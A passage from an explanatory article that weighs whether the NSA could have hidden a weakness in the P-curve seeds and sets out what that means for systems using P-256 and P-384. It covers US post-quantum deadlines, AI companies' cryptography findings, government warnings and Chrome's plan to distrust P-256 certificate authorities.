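Valsorda also treats the rest of the program as fixed. The BADA55 paper showed how much freedom a designer can gain from small technical decisions, and the NSA could have used a different generator or cut its output into seeds differently. A thousand plausible variations would add ten bits to the search space and make a one-in-a-trillion weakness feasible to find. But the same method produced all ten of the published seeds on Valsorda's list, and the earliest run dates from 15 May 1997, three months before P-256. Unless the dates are false, nobody adjusted the method to suit P-256. The NSA also had little reason to disguise a dishonest search this way, because X9.62 accepted any string as a seed and the agency never told anyone how it had made the seeds.

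### Weaknesses common enough to hit

The limit offers much less protection against a common weakness. Valsorda writes that 30 bits are not enough to target "a hypothetical small class of weak curves", but they could be enough to target a larger one. If one acceptable curve in a million were weak, a billion options would include about a thousand weak ones. For a class that large, Valsorda has to rely on the argument from Koblitz and Menezes that outsiders would have noticed the weakness.

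Known attacks give some idea of how common an unknown weakness might be. Bernstein and colleagues estimated how often published attacks would work on curves not designed to resist them. Anomalous curves make up less than one in 2¹⁰⁰ of the curves over P-224's prime, so a designer limited to 30 bits, or about a billion options, would have no realistic hope of finding one. But Bernstein and colleagues also list attacks that work on one curve in 2⁴, 2⁸, 2¹¹, 2¹⁶ and 2²⁵, and a billion options would be enough to find a curve vulnerable to any of these.

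These figures are not a good guide to what the NSA could have hidden, although they make 30 bits look less restrictive than Valsorda suggests. They describe attacks that work when a curve or its twist has an unsuitable number of points. Requiring the curve to have a prime number of points removes the first problem. The twist can still be weak, but anyone can find this by counting its points, and it only harms users whose software fails to check incoming points.

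P-224 has this second problem. The team estimates that about one curve in seven over P-224's prime allows an attack through its twist within 2⁶⁰ steps, so chance is enough to explain it, and the NSA need not have chosen the curve for this weakness.

A backdoor of the kind people feared would therefore have to be common enough for the NSA to find in a small search, yet so obscure that nobody else has recognised it in nearly 30 years. This is unlikely, but the clock readings don't rule it out.

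### The seeds that the program passed over

No known rule explains why only ten of the 21 acceptable seeds on Valsorda's list became published curves. According to Owen, seven of the eleven omitted seeds come from the runs that produced the example curves in the banking standard, and the other four come from the runs that produced P-256 and P-224.

For a given clock reading, these omissions gave the NSA very little choice. For P-256, the agency could at most have chosen the second acceptable curve over the first, which is one bit of choice. It had two bits for P-224 and none for the other three P-curves. Looking at two curves instead of one only doubles the chance of finding a rare weakness.

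If the program was applying a secret test and keeping only weak curves, roughly half of all acceptable curves would have to be weak, because ten of the 21 passed. Owen reports that Anthropic also thought it implausible that the NSA had selected weakened curves, because the program skipped so few candidates. The same reasoning counts against the theory that the NSA was protecting the public by throwing out curves with a flaw only it knew about. If it was, about half of all random curves would have a flaw that outside researchers have missed.

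A harmless extra condition is more likely. Many simple arithmetic tests come out positive for about half of all numbers, and someone could easily have added one to the program without documenting it.

It is also possible that a person made the selection. The program found the curve that the banking standard calls prime192v3 before it found prime192v2, so somebody may have rearranged the results before publication. If that person was picking examples from a longer list, there may never have been a rule for choosing them.

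### B-163 and the base points

The seed of B-163, the smallest of NIST's random curves over binary fields, has no known origin. The 30-bit limit therefore doesn't apply to it, and the NSA could have tried as many seeds as its computers allowed. Of the remaining gaps, this one could most easily hide a weakness. Binary fields are also less reassuring in general. *Safe curves for elliptic-curve cryptography* notes that researchers know of additional classes of weak curves when the size of the field is not a prime number, which is true of all binary fields. Koblitz and Menezes add that some researchers doubt the long-term security of every curve over a binary field, although most experts disagree.

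Still, B-163 matters very little. Hardly anyone uses the binary curves, and the best published general attack would take only about 2⁸¹ steps on a curve of this size, so B-163 would be a poor choice for a new system even if its seed were fully documented. It also gives little reason to suspect P-256, whose seed has its own complete explanation. Anthropic suggests that the program halved the clock reading for the other four binary seeds. If so, somebody had changed the program by the time it generated them, and B-163 may come from yet another version.

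Most of the base points are unexplained too, but they can't contain the kind of weakness people feared. As with secp256k1, an attack that worked with one special base point would work with any other. The P-curves also have a prime number of points, so a designer could not have picked a base point whose multiples cover only a small part of the curve.

The danger in Dual_EC_DRBG came from a secret relationship between two points. ECDSA uses only one, so the comparison is misleading. Some other protocols need a second point, but their designers can derive it from a hash, which prevents anyone from knowing how the two are related. The origin of the base points is therefore mainly of historical interest. The six base points that Anthropic traced all belong to curves from May 1997, so the NSA may have switched to another method before it made the rest.

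### What would settle the matter

The program's source code would resolve most of these questions. It would show whether the program read the clock itself or accepted a number somebody typed in, and whether it applied another test to the curves. It might also explain the remaining base points and B-163. Solinas searched for archives and Weis asked NIST and the NSA, but neither found anything, so the best chance of recovering the code may be a forgotten backup.

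Records of when the program ran would be even more useful than the code. If they showed that the NSA ran it once for P-256 and published the result, the agency's 30 bits of choice would shrink to almost nothing. A sceptic could still object that someone had left other runs out of the records. The X9 committee's papers would be harder to dismiss, since the NSA didn't control them. They might show when each seed reached the committee, which would limit the possible clock readings, as the November 1997 draft does for P-256. *Safe ECC usage* was written without access to those archives and expresses the hope that somebody else on the list had it.

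These documents could show that the NSA did not search for a weak curve, but they could not prove that the curves are strong. An honest designer can still pick a weak curve by accident if a large enough class of weak curves exists. Only mathematical research can address that possibility, and so far the main evidence against it is that mathematicians have not found such a class.

Valsorda has listed all 21 seeds with their positions, so outsiders can test any suspected hidden rule for the skipped ones without the NSA's help. Tossing a coin for each seed would reproduce the NSA's choices only about once in two million attempts, so a simple rule that got all 21 right would be very convincing. Valsorda's suggestion of a bug can also be tested if a copy of the right point-counting software from 1997 survives. If the software wrongly rejected the same eleven curves, that would explain the omissions.

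## What the finding means for systems that use the P-curves

Most people who run systems on the P-curves don't need a complete history of the seeds. They need to decide whether and when to replace the curves, and the October discovery barely affects either decision. The US government had already set dates for moving to post-quantum algorithms, because a large quantum computer would break every elliptic curve. New warnings from governments and AI companies in early December made the move more urgent.

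### Where P-256 and P-384 are in use

A browser that opens a secure website may use a P-curve twice, once to check the site's identity and once to agree on an encryption key.

For the identity check, the site sends a certificate signed by a certificate authority. The authority's signing key has its own certificate, called an intermediate, which is signed with a root key. The browser comes with copies of the root certificates it trusts, and it checks each signature in the chain up to one of them. Any key in the chain can be an ECDSA key on P-256 or P-384. *Why your CA is about to have a busy December* (Hurst, 2026) estimates from public logs that about 23% of unexpired web certificates have an authority key on P-256 above them in the chain. Let's Encrypt, the largest authority, uses P-384 for its ECDSA intermediates.

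To agree on a key, the browser picks a secret number *a* and sends the point *aG*, where *G* is the curve's base point. The server picks a secret number *b* and sends *bG*. Each side then multiplies the point it received by its own secret number, and both arrive at the same result:

*a*(*bG*) = *b*(*aG*) = *abG*

The two parties derive the encryption key from the shared point *abG*. An eavesdropper sees only *aG* and *bG*, and the best published way to compute *abG* from them is to solve the discrete logarithm problem. Many browsers prefer Curve25519 for this key exchange and keep P-256 as a fallback.

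Much hardware supports P-256 too, including the chips that hold passkeys, the security chips in most modern PCs and the smart cards that US federal employees use to log in. This hardware is harder to update than a web server because many chips have a fixed set of algorithms and last for a decade or more.

The US government relies on P-384 for its most sensitive systems. The curve is on CNSA 1.0, the NSA's older list of approved algorithms. That list's successor, CNSA 2.0, contains only algorithms meant to withstand quantum computers.

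### Four questions an operator might ask

Anyone who uses P-256 or P-384 relies on nobody having chosen the curve's numbers dishonestly, the underlying mathematical problem being hard, the software being sound, and no attacker having a large quantum computer. If any one of these conditions fails, the system may be open to attack.

The October finding concerns only whether the NSA chose the seeds honestly. The clock readings left the agency so little freedom that P-256 and P-384 no longer deserve much more suspicion than curves with fully documented numbers.

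The finding is not evidence that the mathematical problem is hard, because the published seeds would have matched the generator even if the problem were easy. People are confident that it is hard because mathematicians have looked for a fast method for four decades and have not published one.

Software that uses a sound curve can still be insecure. In 2022 researchers found that several versions of Java accepted an ECDSA signature of two zeros as valid for any message. The rules for checking signatures require software to reject zeros, but the programmers had left out that test. In 2020 Microsoft fixed a Windows flaw that the NSA had reported. When Windows compared a certificate with a trusted one, it did not check that both used the same base point, so a forger could pass off a certificate as trustworthy by supplying a different base point. Knowing where the curve seeds came from would not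 have helped anyone find or prevent either bug.

A large enough quantum computer would break all elliptic curves, including those with the best-documented origins. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor published a method such a machine could use to recover a private key from a public one. Moving to a bigger curve would not help for long. Hurst, who founded Google's certificate authority, recalls a consensus that P-256 and P-384 would be broken at about the same time, which is why the authority chose the smaller curve. P-256 signatures are shorter and faster to check, so websites loaded faster.

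The quantum threat is more urgent for key agreement than for signatures. Someone who records an encrypted conversation today can read it once a quantum computer is available. A forged signature is only useful while people still accept the key, so an operator who replaces the key in time is safe. Some keys take a very long time to replace, though. A car or an industrial controller may contain a permanent public key for checking software updates, and anyone who could forge a signature for that key could install their own software on the device.

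The October finding therefore gives operators no reason to replace the P-curves or to delay replacing them. Anthropic's advice to change nothing did not mean that operators should postpone a move they had already planned. An organisation that was leaving P-256 partly because it distrusted the NSA can drop that reason, but its other reasons still apply, and the official timetable depends on those.

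### The US timetable

President Trump signed Executive Order 14412, *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (White House, 2026), on 22 June 2026, almost four months before anyone explained the seeds. The order opens by warning that adversaries could build large quantum computers and may already be collecting US data to decrypt later. The White House website numbers the order 14409, so a search for one number may miss sources that use the other.

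National security systems, which include the government's classified and military networks, follow the NSA's separate CNSA 2.0 timetable. The main dates for both are these:

| Deadline | Systems | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | New purchases for national security systems | Quantum-resistant algorithms |
| End of 2030 | High-value and high-impact federal systems | Post-quantum key agreement |
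| End of 2031 | High-value and high-impact federal systems | Post-quantum signatures |
| 2035 | Other federal systems | Complete the move |

Press accounts differ on the later dates. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the order gives agencies until 2035 to finish, with the earlier deadlines for their most important systems. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) says the order moved the final federal deadline from 2035 to 2030. The table follows *Feds*, which is more detailed and would explain how 2030 could be mistaken for a deadline for everyone. The Block's *Trump signs executive orders setting 2031 deadline for post-quantum migration* seems to assign 2030 to high-value assets and 2031 to high-impact systems. Dividing the two dates between keys and signatures makes more sense, since recorded conversations are already at risk.

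These rules bind only federal agencies and their suppliers, but many industries and foreign governments also follow NIST's standards. In November 2024, NIST published a draft plan that proposed to discourage curves with about 112 bits of security, such as P-224, after 2030, and to disallow all elliptic curve signatures, including those on P-256 and P-384, after 2035. Some companies intend to move sooner. Otto reports that Google has set a target of 2029.

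The January deadline comes first but applies only to new purchases. Equipment an agency buys in 2026 may still be running in the mid-2030s, so a chip that supports only elliptic curves would need replacing early. In the guidance that Matishak and Martin describe, the NSA warns that such purchases could lead to "costly hardware replacement".

### Anthropic's lattice papers

The first of the late 2026 announcements concerned the algorithms due to replace elliptic curves. On Monday 30 November, rumours spread that Anthropic had broken something important. Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer who had obtained a copy of the unpublished result, called it "very significant" but said that it did not concern RSA. *Anthropic's cryptography result is real but theoretical, cryptographers say* (Constantin, 2026) also cites Yael Tauman Kalai, a cryptographer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who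 said the work would not threaten today's encryption.

Anthropic then published papers on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Some lattice problems appear to be hard even for quantum computers, and NIST based two of its main post-quantum standards on these problems. ML-KEM lets two computers agree on a key, and ML-DSA produces signatures. The papers describe a theoretical quantum attack that weakens the mathematics behind both standards. According to Otto, Anthropic said the attack was not a practical break but left the company "somewhat less confident" in the two standards over the long run.

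Anthropic showed the work to the US government and a panel of outside cryptographers before publishing it. Matishak and Martin report that it drew a backlash anyway, with experts pointing out that useful quantum computers are still years away.

Waiting until researchers have studied the new attack would mean staying with elliptic curves, which a large quantum computer would certainly break, to avoid algorithms that might one day be weakened. For key agreement, operators can hedge with a hybrid scheme, in which the two computers run an elliptic curve exchange and ML-KEM side by side and mix both results into the encryption key. An attacker has to break both to read the conversation, so adding ML-KEM doesn't make that easier, even if someone later finds a serious flaw in lattice cryptography.

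### The NSA's call and the British confirmation

On Wednesday 2 December, the NSA told the owners, operators and suppliers of national security systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. The same day, in a joint statement with the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), it said American AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affect "the security of some cryptography currently in use". The three agencies judged that these discoveries did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". That wording does not rule out a threat that takes time to develop or affects only a few targets.

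Otto lists what the NSA asked organisations to do:

- make an inventory of the public-key algorithms they use;
- modernise the systems that issue and manage their certificates;
- identify equipment that nobody can update and decide what to do about it;
- move secure web services to TLS 1.3 with approved settings.

The inventory is probably the hardest part for a large organisation. Elliptic curves are used in printers, door locks, payment terminals and software libraries whose original developers have left, and few owners of these systems have ever needed to know that.

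The guidance also tells operators to find and remove several unapproved methods, including some that websites, software publishers and cryptocurrencies widely use. According to Matishak and Martin, these methods were never approved for national security systems, and the guidance does not say that anyone has broken or weakened them. It allows larger versions of established algorithms, such as 3,072-bit RSA, as a stopgap for systems that cannot yet move, and it leaves the lattice standards unchanged. *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) reports the NSA's warning that adversaries are already collecting data to decrypt once the breakthroughs mature.

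Because the call came two days after the lattice papers, many readers assumed it was about them. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) corrected this on 3 December. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, said that the new discovery concerned other algorithms, already in use, and was "not in the same ballpark" as the lattice research. He also said that "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). The NCSC had learned of the new discovery from the United States through classified channels. Whitehouse would not name the algorithms or say whether the threat involved quantum computers.

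The British advice was calmer. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, urged organisations with sensitive data or critical systems to speed up, but recommended "a measured approach" for most others, which still had more ordinary security problems to fix. The two agencies' advice may have differed because the NSA was addressing people who protect military secrets, while Horne's audience included small businesses.

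The NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* adds that cryptography is developing faster than people are used to. Agility here means building systems so that their owners can swap one algorithm for another without redesigning everything. An organisation that already had this ability in October would have had much less difficulty in December. The argument for agility is not wrong just because companies that sell migration tools also make it and profit from it.

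### The joint statement of 5 December

On Saturday 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are "in the underlying mathematics and have always existed", so they are not software bugs that can be patched. They do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics. The companies see no immediate threat to the public and said that the findings are unrelated to Anthropic's lattice papers.

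These findings bear on whether mathematical problems are as hard as people believed, which the October work did not address. The statement names no algorithm, so operators cannot tell from it whether the P-curves are affected. Some people objected to the guesses about P-256 that followed the NSA's call. The Korean news report *비트코인 secp256k1 곡선, 펜 플롯 작품으로 재탄생…출처 불분명 상수 없는 곡선* (채, 2026) says that Kobeissi thought the evidence for them very weak. It also quotes Rob Joyce, a former head of cybersecurity at the NSA, who called the advice a strategic wake-up call and not a tactical emergency. Both spoke before the companies published their statement, but the statement does not settle the argument.

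Operators do not have to settle which algorithm is affected either, because the recommended response is the same in each case. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, reported on 3 December that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still wanted businesses to adopt the new algorithms quickly. The companies' statement two days later made that assurance less comforting and the advice to move quickly more persuasive.

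Anthropic and OpenAI are following the advice themselves. They had planned to migrate their systems over several years but now intend to finish in the first half of 2027, with the most critical systems done earlier. Moving a large company's systems that quickly is expensive and disruptive, so the new schedule is good evidence that they take the findings seriously. Smaller firms may not be able to move as fast, because they have to wait for their suppliers.

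The companies said they had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. They said they look for weaknesses because finding them early gives defenders time, and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries. They also said that American laboratories are not the only ones doing such research. If that is right, secrecy can give defenders some time, but nobody knows how much. That uncertainty is a reason to treat the official deadlines as the latest acceptable dates.

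### Chrome and P-256 certificate authorities

Chrome has set the first firm deadline for many websites. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026), published on 3 December, says that from 15 March 2027 Chrome intends to stop trusting certificate authority keys that use ECDSA on P-256. Visitors to a site whose certificate chain includes such a key will then see a full-page warning.

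Google's stated reason is that Chrome is speeding up the web's move to post-quantum cryptography "to reflect increased urgency". Google does not say in its announcement that P-256 is broken or mention the seeds. Distrust of the seeds would be a strange motive, because Chrome will keep accepting authorities that use P-384, and the same NSA program produced P-384's seed two weeks after P-256's.

The rule covers the root and intermediate keys but not the key in the site's own certificate. A site with a P-256 key will keep working as long as every authority above it uses something else. Private authorities, which companies set up for their internal networks, are exempt. Google strongly encourages site operators to replace their own P-256 keys too, and recommends hybrid key agreement with ML-KEM.

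By Hurst's count, 340 of the authority certificates that Chrome trusts have P-256 keys, and they belong to eight of the 43 organisations in Chrome's programme. His 23% of web certificates is close to Google's own figure of about 25%. The burden is very uneven:

| Certificate authority | Share of all unexpired web certificates that depend on its P-256 keys |
|---|---|
| Google Trust Services | 15.2% |
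| Sectigo | 5.8% |
| SSL.com | 2.0% |
| Five others together | Under 0.1% |

Nearly all of Google's share comes from a single intermediate, WE1. Google has therefore imposed most of the work on its own certificate authority, which suggests that it considers the change important. Google Trust Services also had no ECDSA intermediates on a larger curve when Hurst counted, so it needs to create some or issue certificates from RSA keys instead. SSL.com, by contrast, already had 48 of its 52 ECDSA intermediates on larger curves.

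Most site owners will have little to do. Web certificates are short-lived, and Hurst expects nearly all the affected ones to expire before the deadline, so hosting companies can replace them at an ordinary renewal. Visitors are most likely to see the warning page on sites where somebody installed a long-lived certificate by hand and forgot about it.

Certificates that depend on P-384 will have to change again, since a quantum computer would break that curve too. One obstacle is that quantum-resistant signatures are much larger. An ECDSA signature takes 64 bytes on P-256 and 96 on P-384, but the smallest ML-DSA signature takes 2,420, and a browser has to download several signatures each time it connects to a new site. Chrome's solution is a new format called Merkle Tree Certificates, in which an authority signs a large batch of certificates at once and each site sends a short proof that its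 certificate belongs to the batch. Google says it is working with authorities to make these available very early in 2027.
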